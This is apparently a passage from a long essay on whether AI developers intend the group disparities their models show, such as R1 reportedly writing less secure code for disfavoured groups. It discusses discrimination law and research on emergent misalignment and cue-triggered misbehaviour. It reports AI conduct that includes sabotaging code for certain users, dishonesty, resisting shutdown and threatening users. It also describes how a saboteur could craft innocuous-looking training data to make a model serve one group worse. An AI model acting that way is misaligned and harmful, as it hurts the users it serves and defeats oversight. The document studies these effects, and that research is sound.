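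The moral principle of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, builds on this distinction. It permits some harms as side effects of a good and proportionate aim, but forbids causing them as a means to that aim. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates the principle with the trolley problem. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. They are less approving when the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the one man, which makes his death the means of saving the others.

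Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also turn the distinction into a calculation. They assume an agent that knows what each outcome is worth to it and chooses the action with the highest expected value. To find out which outcomes it intended, one imagines that it would get some of them anyway, even if it did something else:

value of the action taken ≤ value of the best alternative, with those outcomes guaranteed

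The agent intended the smallest set of outcomes that would leave it no reason to act as it did if it already had them. Suppose that obeying the law is worth 10 points to the Velt company and that labelling the answers loses it 1 point. Which outcomes the company intended then depends on how much it values worse code for the Velt.

| Value of worse code to the company | Labelling the answers | Not labelling, but compliant anyway | Not labelling, but code worse anyway | Not labelling, but both anyway | What the company intended |
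|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (would rather avoid it) | 7 | 10 | −2 | 8 | Compliance |
| 0.5 (mildly pleased) | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Compliance |
| 5 (wants it) | 14 | 10 | 5 | 15 | Compliance and worse code |

In the last row, neither outcome alone would make the company stop, so both were among its reasons. This resembles the Supreme Court's "at least in part" wording. As the middle row shows, a company can welcome a group's misfortune without having intended it, if the misfortune made no difference to the decision. So emails in which managers joke about the Velt's broken websites would be suspicious but would not prove purpose.

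Means and side effects are hard to distinguish when the two are almost the same event. Courts do not excuse a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on the plane, even if he claims that he did not need the passengers to die. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the law treats such extremely likely side effects as "obliquely" intended. Anscombe likewise ridiculed the idea that people can settle what they intend by making a little speech to themselves.

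A developer could try a similar excuse. An official might tell the company to make its assistant useless to Velt organisations. Refusals would attract attention, so the company trains the assistant to write programs that run but fail under attack. Its managers then insist that they wanted the software to be useless but never wanted anyone to steal Velt members' data. The excuse fails because the security flaws are the means of making the software useless, so the company couldn't remove them and still carry out its plan. A company that trains its assistant only to disapprove of Velt organisations could fix every flaw in the code and still have everything it wanted.

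### When a good motive is no defence

British courts have taken a different view of direct discrimination, the nearest British equivalent of disparate treatment. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a man of 61 had to pay 75 pence to swim at a council leisure centre that his wife could enter free. The council admitted people of pensionable age free, apparently to help those whose income had fallen in retirement. Pensionable age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A majority of the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this was direct sex discrimination because the man would have been treated like his wife but for his sex. Lord Ackner wrote that the council's motive was "nothing to the point". The minority thought the council had charged the man because he was not a pensioner.

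The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009) followed the majority. JFS, a Jewish school with too few places, gave preference to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, which usually depended on whether their mother was Jewish. The judges ruled by five votes to four that this was direct racial discrimination, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports. Lord Phillips, one of the five, stressed that he was not calling the school racist in the ordinary sense. He explained that the "grounds" of a decision can mean either its motive or the facts it was based on, and that only the facts matter for direct discrimination. If a shopkeeper tells a fat black man, "I do not serve people like you," a court needs to know whether he meant the man's weight or his race, but not why he objects to it.

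"Intentional discrimination" can mean a hostile aim, or only the deliberate use of a trait to classify people. Páez notes that the American term "disparate treatment" covers both. Someone who says that DeepSeek discriminated intentionally against Falun Gong might mean either, and the second is much easier to prove.

Even the easier claim is harder to apply to a model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) notes a growing view among scholars that algorithms can discriminate directly under EU law, in which case a developer generally could not defend the result as justified. The discriminator may not even have to be aware of discriminating. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) notes that in the UK a manager's implicit bias can amount to direct discrimination. On this reasoning, it could be enough that Velt clients would have received better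 code if they had not been Velt.

But the council and the school had written down the rules they applied, whereas nobody at the Velt company ever decided that being Velt was a reason to give someone bad code. That connection exists only in the model's weights. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that discrimination is direct when the discriminator regards the trait as a factor in favour of treating someone badly. The company regarded being Velt that way when it decided how the assistant should describe the faith, but not when it came to code. So the insecure code would count as direct discrimination under the "but for" test, but probably not under Campbell and Smith's.

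### Four training decisions

The definitions can be tried on four versions of the Velt case, all of which end with the same gap in code quality.

| What happened | The company's state of mind about the worse code | Did anyone act "because of" the harm? | Did anyone intend it under tort law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains disapproval to comply with the law, and code quality falls without its knowledge | Reckless, negligent or not at fault, depending on what it had reason to expect | No | No |
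| It then learns of the gap and releases the model anyway | Knowing | Not on these facts alone | Yes, the company |
| It degrades the code on purpose | Purposeful | Yes, the company | Yes, the company |
| A contractor degrades the code secretly | Reckless, negligent or not at fault, depending on its checks | Yes, the contractor | Yes, the contractor |

When a company learns of the gap and releases the model anyway, the disparity is still a policy side effect, because the training that caused it was not aimed at the code. But the company's fault changes. The release is a second decision, and managers who had no harmful purpose during training might have one by then. How difficult the gap was to fix is useful evidence of their purpose. If fixing the code would have delayed the launch by three months, the managers probably went ahead in spite of the harm. If engineers offered them a tested fix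 that had no drawbacks and they turned it down, it is hard to think of an explanation other than that somebody wanted the gap.

A company can degrade the code on purpose without hating anyone. Its managers might do it only to please an official who controls their licence, and privately feel sorry for the Velt. They would still be acting because of the harm, since the harm is how they please the official.

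The secret contractor shows why an accusation should name a person or an organisation. The contractor targeted a group deliberately, and did so from inside the company's training process, since the company pays the contractor to write demonstrations. But the contractor acted alone. A court may hold a company liable for what people do while working for it, but this doesn't mean that its leaders shared the contractor's purpose. The leaders' own fault depends on what they did to prevent sabotage, such as having a second person review each demonstration. If they discover the flaws and release the model anyway, they are in the same position as a company that knowingly releases a model with a side effect.

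If a developer releases a model knowing that it treats some groups worse, many people would call the harm intentional, even without evidence that anyone wanted it. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told visitors to a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme. The chairman knows the programme will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care about that at all. Of the visitors who heard this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

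Some researchers think the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's judgment, and others think the ordinary idea of intentional action already includes a moral judgment. Either way, a widespread feeling that a developer harmed a group intentionally is poor evidence of what the developer was trying to do. Readers can check their own judgment by imagining the opposite effect. If training R1 on Party values had accidentally made its code for Tibetans more secure, few people would say that DeepSeek had intentionally protected them.

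### Whether a model can intend it

All the definitions so far concern people and companies, and applying them to the model itself is more controversial. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that computer scientists have for decades used the concept of intention to design artificial agents without agreeing on a formal definition, and that one well-known textbook calls the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

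*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the dispute over inner states by looking at behaviour. It builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea, but its behavioural version does not require knowing what the agent values. If the agent acts differently once an experimenter guarantees some outcome, that outcome was among the reasons for its original action.

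One of their examples is a game-playing program from earlier research. Its designers trained it to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program kept running to the right. So getting the coin had never been its reason for running there, but nobody could have known this from its behaviour in the original levels.

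Ward and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance to the user.

The method can also attribute the wrong intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user how to make explosives. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

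In a similar test of R1, the prompt would have to guarantee that a Tibetan client's software will be insecure whatever code R1 writes, for example by stating that another supplier's broken login system is already installed. If R1 then wrote secure code, Ward and colleagues' definition would count the earlier flaws as intended. But mentioning a broken login system might itself prompt more secure code. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to add the same sentence for a client in Norway and see whether the code improved just as much. CrowdStrike's audit included no such condition.

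Even a clear result would not show what the developer intended, because a developer can intend harm when the model does not, and the reverse. Engineers who want to harm the Velt can train a model on programs without password checks. The model may then only imitate those programs, however insecure the client already is. A model might also learn from novels and news reports that rebels deserve sabotage, and adapt its methods to sabotage them, although nobody at the company wanted it to.

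In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies that design and deploy AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than look for intentions in AI systems. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company could otherwise escape them by letting a machine without intentions do the work. Where a rule does require intent, the law could treat a program as intending the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Feeney's lawyers relied on the same presumption about legislators and lost, but in that case the court had direct evidence of what the legislators wanted.

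The proposal is more convincing for assigning liability than for understanding models. A Velt bank that loses its customers' data should not have to prove what the assistant was trying to do. But someone deciding whether to keep using the assistant has good reason to care whether it responds to circumstances like an agent with a goal. If it does, it might find new ways to cause the same harm.

### Why intent matters, and how far

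Intent most obviously affects blame. Most people judge a company that sabotages software used by a minority more harshly than one that failed to test it, and the law sets penalties accordingly. Under the Model Penal Code, when the grade of an offence depends on state of mind, a person who was only reckless is guilty of a lower grade than one who acted purposely.

Intent also matters for prediction. Managers who ordered one hidden flaw may have ordered others, perhaps triggered by names that no auditor has tried, and may have hidden them from standard security tests. If the model's disapproval of a group has merely affected the code it writes, the places to look next are other tasks for the same group, such as translation or medical advice. A particular model's behavior depends on its training, not on anyone's intent as such, but a company's intent is a good guide to how its next model will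 behave, because a company that made a mistake wants to correct it, unlike a saboteur.

Intent doesn't change the harm to the person who receives the code. If R1 writes a Tibetan bank's secret keys directly into a program, thieves can use them just as easily whether DeepSeek planned the flaw or never knew about it. Either way, the bank needs a warning and a repair, and both can happen without proof of motive. Requiring such proof would leave many victims without help, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Páez adds, quoting the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, that deliberately skewed data or mislabelled examples will look the same as an accident.

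British law sensibly separates liability from remedy. In a 1989 judgment that Lord Phillips quoted in the JFS case, Lord Goff wrote that an intention to discriminate is not necessary for liability, though it may be relevant to the remedy. For a language model, this would mean that a well-established disparity is enough to require a repair, while fines and exclusion from public contracts would depend on evidence of purpose or knowledge.

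Páez proposes negligence as a middle way for hiring software. An employer would be liable for discrimination that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. He argues that employers can foresee bias even in a system whose workings they don't understand. So many hiring algorithms had proved biased by 2021 that employers should expect bias by default, even if they cannot predict its form. Amazon, for example, had abandoned a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés to mark down the word "women's". A rejected applicant would then have to show only that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to show that it did.

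The argument is weaker for R1. Bias in hiring software was widely known by 2021, but the first public reports of R1 writing less secure code for disfavoured groups came eight months after its release. A careful developer in January 2025 might have tested whether the model insulted Tibetans without thinking to test the security of the login pages it wrote for them. Developers who train political attitudes into a model today have much less excuse, since the reports are public and the test takes little effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blame supports both points, because it judges people by what they should have known, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, and reduces the blame when avoiding the harm would have taken a lot of effort.

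A negligence standard also corrects a bad incentive by treating the failure to audit a model for group disparities as itself a fault. If only purpose and knowledge count, a company that audits takes a legal risk, because if it finds a disparity, it must either fix it or knowingly release the model with it. The company can avoid that risk by not auditing, unless someone can prove that it suspected a disparity.

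## How correlated training signals harm a group nobody targeted

CrowdStrike's guess about R1 assumes that training a model on politics can change how it writes a login page. This is possible because training adjusts weights that many kinds of answer share, so a change made for one kind of request affects others. Developers depend on this effect, because it usually lets a model that has practised following instructions mostly in English follow them in French too. But it can also spread harm from the subject the developers were working on to one they never considered.

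### A worked example

At the imaginary coding company, staff mark sympathetic answers about the Velt faith as unsafe, and the assistant learns to refuse questions about the faith. Suppose the network computes a number for every prompt, which one could call wariness, and that a higher number makes it more likely to refuse and also makes it write less careful code. It might have learned to link wariness with careless work in pretraining, from novels and forum posts in which people who distrust someone also help them carelessly.

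Two features of the prompt determine the number:

wariness = a × (1 if the prompt names the Velt, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if it asks about religion, otherwise 0)

The weights a and b start at 0. Every training example names the Velt, asks about religion and has a target wariness of 1. After each example, the training procedure raises the weight of every feature present by a tenth of the remaining error. The first error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.1, which makes wariness 0.2. The next error is 0.8, so both rise to 0.18. They eventually settle at 0.5 each, because the two features always appear together and nothing in the examples shows which one matters.

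A Velt client then asks for a login page. The prompt mentions the Velt but contains no question about religion, so wariness is 0.5. If each full point of wariness adds 16 percentage points to the flaw rate, the rate rises from 19% to 27%, even though no training example contained code.

The result also depends on what else is in the training data. In this table, a "normal" answer has a target wariness of 0.

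| Training examples | Weight on the name | Weight on religion | Flawed code for Velt clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of questions about the Velt faith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Those refusals, plus normal answers about other faiths | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Those refusals, plus normal help for Velt clients with other subjects | 0 | 1 | 19% |

Adding normal answers about other faiths as a precaution makes the code worse, because the new examples show that religion is no reason to refuse, which puts all the weight on the name. Adding normal help for Velt clients fixes the code, but the assistant then refuses questions about every faith. A real network given all three kinds of example could learn to refuse only when both features are present, but this formula cannot express that rule.

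Training would adjust the model in the same way if nobody had chosen the refusals, for example if the company had bought old conversations that happened to contain them. So a side effect of a policy and an inherited correlation can work the same way inside the model.

The example assumes that refusals and careless code depend on the same number. Finding out whether real models have links like this would take experiments.

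### When bad code produces bad attitudes

The best-known evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from "Emergent Misalignment", a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. In this dataset, users asked for help with Python code and the assistant gave them insecure programs without warning them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned.

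Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One gave secure code in response to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the second dataset write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so the lack of broad misalignment isn't explained by the model learning less about writing flaws. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant, because a teacher's request gives it a non-malicious reason to write flawed code and an ordinary user's request doesn't.

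If they are right, the wording of a refusal could affect how far the behavior spreads. An assistant that tells users "I can't discuss this under local law" has an innocent reason to refuse, but one that calls the Velt dangerous has a reason to treat them badly in other situations too.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), however, found some misalignment when they repeated the control in *Conditional misalignment*. They used GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and worded the test questions as requests for class materials. The model trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without that wording. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%. So an innocent explanation in the training data doesn't always remove the bad behaviour, but can confine it to prompts that resemble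 that data.

Other researchers have found the effect fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples' answers differed in length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. Similarly, R1's insecure code for Tibetans might reflect something like hostility or just poorer programming.

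Researchers also disagree about why the behaviour spreads. A popular explanation is that the model adopts a generally malicious character, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on each of 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to the training prompts tended to draw the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. When they prompted models to act evil instead of training them, they found no consistent pattern of this kind.

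### A harm that waits for a cue

A group disparity is narrower than general misalignment because it appears only when a prompt mentions the group. Dubiński and colleagues produced a similarly narrow effect by training GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking, each in a general version and a version about the sea.

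The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question included "in the maritime industry". It also gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness.

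This resembles the second row of the Velt table. Fish distinguished the poisoned recipes from the others, so the model's bad behaviour became associated with fish and the sea. A model could learn to mistreat an ethnic group in the same way if the group's name distinguished the bad examples in a dataset. But a poisoned recipe, unlike a refusal to discuss religion, is plainly an attempt to hurt someone.

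Developers can easily miss this kind of harm in testing. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. A developer who ran only the standard questions could honestly report that the model had passed. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples reduced the effect in a model trained on insecure code alone, but did not eliminate it. The researchers found similar hidden effects in DeepSeek-V3.1, a later relative of R1's base model.

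### The direction that matters for DeepSeek

Emergent misalignment is weaker support for CrowdStrike's explanation than it may seem, because the original experiment showed bad code leading to bad attitudes, while CrowdStrike's explanation has political attitudes leading to bad code. The first effect does not guarantee the second. You can infer a lot about someone's character from learning that they sabotage software, but very little about how they write software from learning that they support the Chinese Communist Party.

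Li and colleagues' results give some reasons to doubt that training a model in political attitudes would affect the code it writes. Such training would mostly consist of questions and answers in plain language, which look very different from requests for code. In their experiments, the effect of training weakened as prompts became less similar to the training data. When they kept the content of training examples the same but changed the format, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as code, misalignment fell by about half on average. Other researchers had argued that different kinds of bad training change a model's activations in much the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for datasets of bad medical and financial advice, but the changes from medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. If advice and code affect a model in such different ways, political training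 might not affect its code at all.

On the other hand, the group's name appears in both the political training and the coding request, which should link the two more closely. The fish experiment shows that a cue of this kind can carry bad behaviour to an unrelated subject. There is also evidence that misalignment can start from something much milder than sabotage. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Anders Woodruff, who trained a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that it became misaligned on other subjects. Training on attitudes therefore affected broader behaviour, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires, although the tastes concerned no group and the misbehaviour occurred in conversation rather than in code.

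R1's refusals show that its treatment of Falun Gong extends to programming, but they don't show why. DeepSeek's safety data may have included coding requests from Falun Gong that staff marked as unsafe. In that case, R1 would have learned to refuse these requests directly, rather than by generalizing from other kinds of requests.

A direct test would use an open model and an invented group, the Velt. Researchers would train one copy of the model to disapprove of the Velt, using only conversations about religion and politics, and another copy on neutral text of the same length that mentions the Velt equally often. Both copies would then do the same coding tasks for Velt clients and for others. If only the first copy wrote worse code for the Velt, disapproval alone would be enough to cause the harm. If both did, the cause would be something simpler, such as a habit of answering in prose when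 the name appears. A third copy, trained to disapprove of a different invented group, would show whether the harm is limited to the group the model disapproves of.

Even a clear positive result would show only that R1's flaws could have arisen this way, but it would fill the main gap in CrowdStrike's explanation. A clear negative result on several large models would make that explanation much less likely.

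### Ordinary data with surprising effects

Insecure code is obviously risky training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, asked whether data that looks harmless can have such effects too. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed, and used automated methods to search for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would produce each one. The search favoured datasets that looked like ordinary training material and did not reveal their effect to other language models.

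The researchers scored each candidate dataset by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on it, and ended up with 6,575 datasets that made one of the behaviours more common. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. When the researchers trained five other models on the datasets, 72% had a significant effect on all five models.

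They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the data and predict its effect. After they excluded four people who failed an attention check, 21 participants made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours each time. The participants were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. A frontier model from OpenAI was right in 86%.

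Chance was as high as 50% because many datasets caused several behaviours. The researchers discovered this after the study and decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset caused. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour the search had aimed for, the participants scored 21% and the OpenAI model 57%, against 12.5% by chance. The original scores are a better guide to foresight because, under the new rule, someone could have done about as well as the experts without reading anything, by answering every time that the dataset would make a model more likely to resist shutdown. About two thirds of the datasets did this, and the OpenAI model usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour.

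By either measure, the experts did somewhat better than chance but could not reliably predict what the data would do.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Training can give a model a very specific fault, such as misbehaving only when someone mentions the sea, without anyone having set that fault as a goal. These results therefore weaken the common argument that the groups for which R1 writes worse code match Beijing's opponents too closely for the pattern to be an accident. The match is still evidence that the training data contains something political, but that would be true whether the cause was deliberate targeting or a side effect of policy.

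Ye and colleagues' study cannot show how often ordinary training data has bad effects, because they searched specifically for datasets that did. To estimate that, researchers would have to randomly sample real training datasets and test models before and after training on each. The effects were also often small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same data.

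The study also shows that harmless-looking data doesn't rule out deliberate targeting. A saboteur could use the same search to find examples that would make a model serve one group worse and still pass human review. If DeepSeek published its training data and nobody found any suspicious examples about Tibet, deliberate targeting would be less likely, but still possible.

Negligence depends on how much a careful developer would have expected. The experts in the study had to guess the effects of data that a search had selected for being misleading. A developer could much more easily imagine that teaching a model that a group is dangerous would make it serve that group worse, at least after someone had pointed out the link. But Betley and colleagues published the first evidence of emergent misalignment only in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1.

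A developer that cannot predict a side effect can still test the finished model for one. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate part of this testing. Their program gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change. One language model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and another uses that description to tell apart new, unlabeled answers from the two versions. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the program identified the persona in every run.

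They also compared a small Llama model with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Using prompts on 135 topics, the program confirmed a difference in behaviour on about 108, so DeepSeek's training changed the model in many ways besides its reasoning. But the program can find an unexpected difference only if somebody includes prompts that bring it out. The first set of prompts was about personality and opinions, and two other sets covered common misconceptions and stereotypes, so the comparison would not have revealed insecure code for Tibetan clients.

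### A side effect that a developer admitted

Developers rarely publish accounts of training that went wrong, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains one. The company had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, to improve its business skills and make it harder for adversarial AI agents to exploit. It then found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic learned this after releasing the model.

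Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which lowered the model's performance. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 finished with about $10,900 at its highest effort setting, while Opus 4.8 finished with about $3,000. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

The case involves no disparity between groups. The main evidence that Anthropic did not want a dishonest model is its own word, though it is hard to see what the company would gain from inventing the story. The case shows that a developer with a large safety staff can choose a reasonable goal, train for it and get a harmful trait as well. It also shows why such effects can last. People inside a company defend training that makes a model better at something, and removing the harm may mean giving up the benefit.

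The same document reports a milder problem that does concern groups. On some sensitive requests, Opus 4.8's willingness to help can depend on which country it infers the user's situation involves. Its answers to contested political questions can also shift towards the view most associated with the language the request is written in. Anthropic observed both in its own tests and lists them alongside other behaviour that concerns it.

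### Helping one group at another's expense

Even an attempt to make a model fairer can have a side effect. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to answer as people of different countries, ages, sexes and levels of education, rating from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives. They compared the models' answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes.

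The Polish model Bielik was worst at imitating certain groups of Americans. On the question about God, it answered 5 about 90% of the time for men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, while 37% of the real men had answered 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on how the five worst-matched American groups had answered other questions, leaving out everything about religion. The mismatch on the question about God then fell by an average of 16.8% for those five groups.

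Bielik's error in imitating Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%, and it rose for 20 of the 23 groups. Its imitation of Slovak groups improved by 10.4%, although the training data did not mention them. This seems to be because training pushed Bielik's answers upwards for everyone. Real Americans gave an average answer of 6.7 and Slovaks 6.4, so higher answers suited both, but the Chinese average was 2.8. The five groups that Bielik imitated worst were all American before the training and all made up of older Chinese people afterwards.

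A developer could easily have missed this. Across the 58 groups the training did not target, the average change was not statistically significant because improvements partly cancelled out the harm. The harm appeared only when the researchers looked at each country separately.

They also tried to improve the Chinese model Qwen's imitation of five Chinese groups. This time the imitation got worse for four of the groups and hardly changed for the fifth. Someone who saw only the result might suspect a company of training Qwen to misrepresent older Chinese people, when the researchers had wanted it to imitate them more accurately.

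The experiment used a single survey question and measured how well a model imitates a group, not how well it serves that group's members. It supports a limited but useful conclusion, that training can cause a single shift that helps one group and harms another.

### Stereotypes without a difference

All of these effects began with something real in the training data, but a model can also form a stereotype when the groups do not differ at all. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago had models repeatedly assign members of invented groups to jobs, and told the models after each choice how the worker had done. Every group was equally good at every job, but the models still began to sort the groups into different jobs, more strongly than human participants did in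 the same task. Newer and larger models showed more of this bias.

The models' own choices cause this by limiting the evidence they see. Suppose the first Velt worker fails as a driver and the next succeeds as a cook. A model optimizing its score will send later Velt workers to the kitchen, where most of them succeed, and never learn that they drive as well as anyone else. Each choice is reasonable given what the model has seen, but the apparent difference in driving ability isn't real.

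This happened within a single series of decisions and did not change the models' weights, so it cannot directly explain a disparity like R1's. But developers often train models on records of earlier decisions. If a company collected these job assignments as examples of good work, the next model could learn to associate Velt people with kitchen work, even though the correlation had no basis in the world and nobody who produced it was prejudiced.

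### When the intent belongs to a government

Sometimes a correlation in the training data reflects someone's intent, though not the developer's. In six studies published in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues traced the influence of state media from newspapers to chatbots. Comparing many countries, they found that models speak more favourably of governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That comparison alone could not establish the cause, because those countries differ in many other ways.

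The researchers therefore looked more closely at China. They found that datasets used to train language models contained articles the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. When they trained an open model further on such articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the causal claim because the researchers controlled the added training text. Their audits of commercial models in Chinese and English fit the same explanation.

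Chinese officials intend state media to influence opinion. A developer in California who collects Chinese web pages to improve a model's Chinese may have no opinion about the Party, but the model will still absorb some of what the officials wanted people to believe. If those pages also describe Uyghurs mainly as extremists, the model could absorb that too. But Waight and colleagues studied attitudes towards the government, not the quality of help that any minority receives. Whether a hostile attitude would lead a model to write insecure code is as uncertain here as in CrowdStrike's explanation.

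DeepSeek's position is more complicated than the Californian developer's because the Chinese state both regulates the company and shapes much of the Chinese text available to it. R1 could have learned the Party's view of Falun Gong from web pages, from the company's own safety labels, or from both. Training on either source would push the same weights in the same direction, so a single disparity could be partly an inherited correlation and partly a side effect of policy.

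## When the burden of explaining shifts to the developer

DeepSeek holds most of the records that could show why R1 treats some groups worse, including its training data, its safety labels and its instructions to staff. Employment lawyers often face the same problem, because usually only the employer knows why it rejected an applicant. Courts deal with it through rules about the burden of proof, which determine who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under burden-shifting rules, once the accuser presents modest initial evidence, the other side must explain its conduct.

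Legislators and judges made these rules for employers, landlords and shops. Applying them to R1 helps us work out what explanation a developer owes and what follows if the developer gives none or a false one, but it doesn't predict what a court would do.

### Three steps from a hiring dispute

Percy Green, a black mechanic, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis until the company laid him off in 1964. He thought its employment practices were racist, and he and other activists stalled their cars on the roads to its plant to block the morning shift. When the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing his part in the protests.

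In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps for deciding such cases under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination.

The applicant begins with a showing that lawyers call a prima facie case. Green could make it by proving that he belonged to a racial minority and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, and that the company rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations, which are that the job did not exist or that the applicant could not do it.

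The employer must then state a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason. The justices accepted the illegal protest as such a reason, because Title VII does not require a company to rehire someone who deliberately blocked its gates.

Finally, the applicant gets a fair chance to show that this reason is a pretext, not the true one. The best evidence would have been that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had acted against it just as seriously. The justices also mentioned how the company had treated Green as an employee, how it had reacted to his lawful activism, and statistics about its employment of black workers. They warned that general statistics might not settle why a company made a particular decision. The case went back for a new trial, which Green lost.

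### What a false reason proves

The U.S. Supreme Court limited what the employer must show at this step in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). An appeals court had required a state agency to prove its reasons for dismissing a woman who alleged sex discrimination, and the justices held that this requirement was too strict. According to the legal website Syfert, the employer has to produce admissible evidence from which a judge or jury could rationally conclude that it did not discriminate (the burden of production), but it does not have to persuade them that the stated reason was the real one (the burden of persuasion). Only the burden of production shifts to the employer, so the plaintiff must still persuade the court that the employer intentionally discriminated.

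To meet its burden of production, the employer must offer evidence of a reasonably specific explanation, and a lawyer's assertion in argument is not evidence. If the employer says nothing and the court believes the plaintiff's initial showing, the plaintiff wins.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor at a halfway house, lost his job after his employer accused him of breaking rules. The trial judge found that this was not the real reason, because colleagues had got away with similar or worse violations. But he ruled for the employer because he thought Hicks's boss might have had a personal grudge rather than a racial one. The employer had not claimed this, and the boss had denied having a grudge. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that rejecting an employer's reasons does not automatically entitle the plaintiff to win. The dissenters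 objected that plaintiffs would now have to disprove reasons their employers had never offered.

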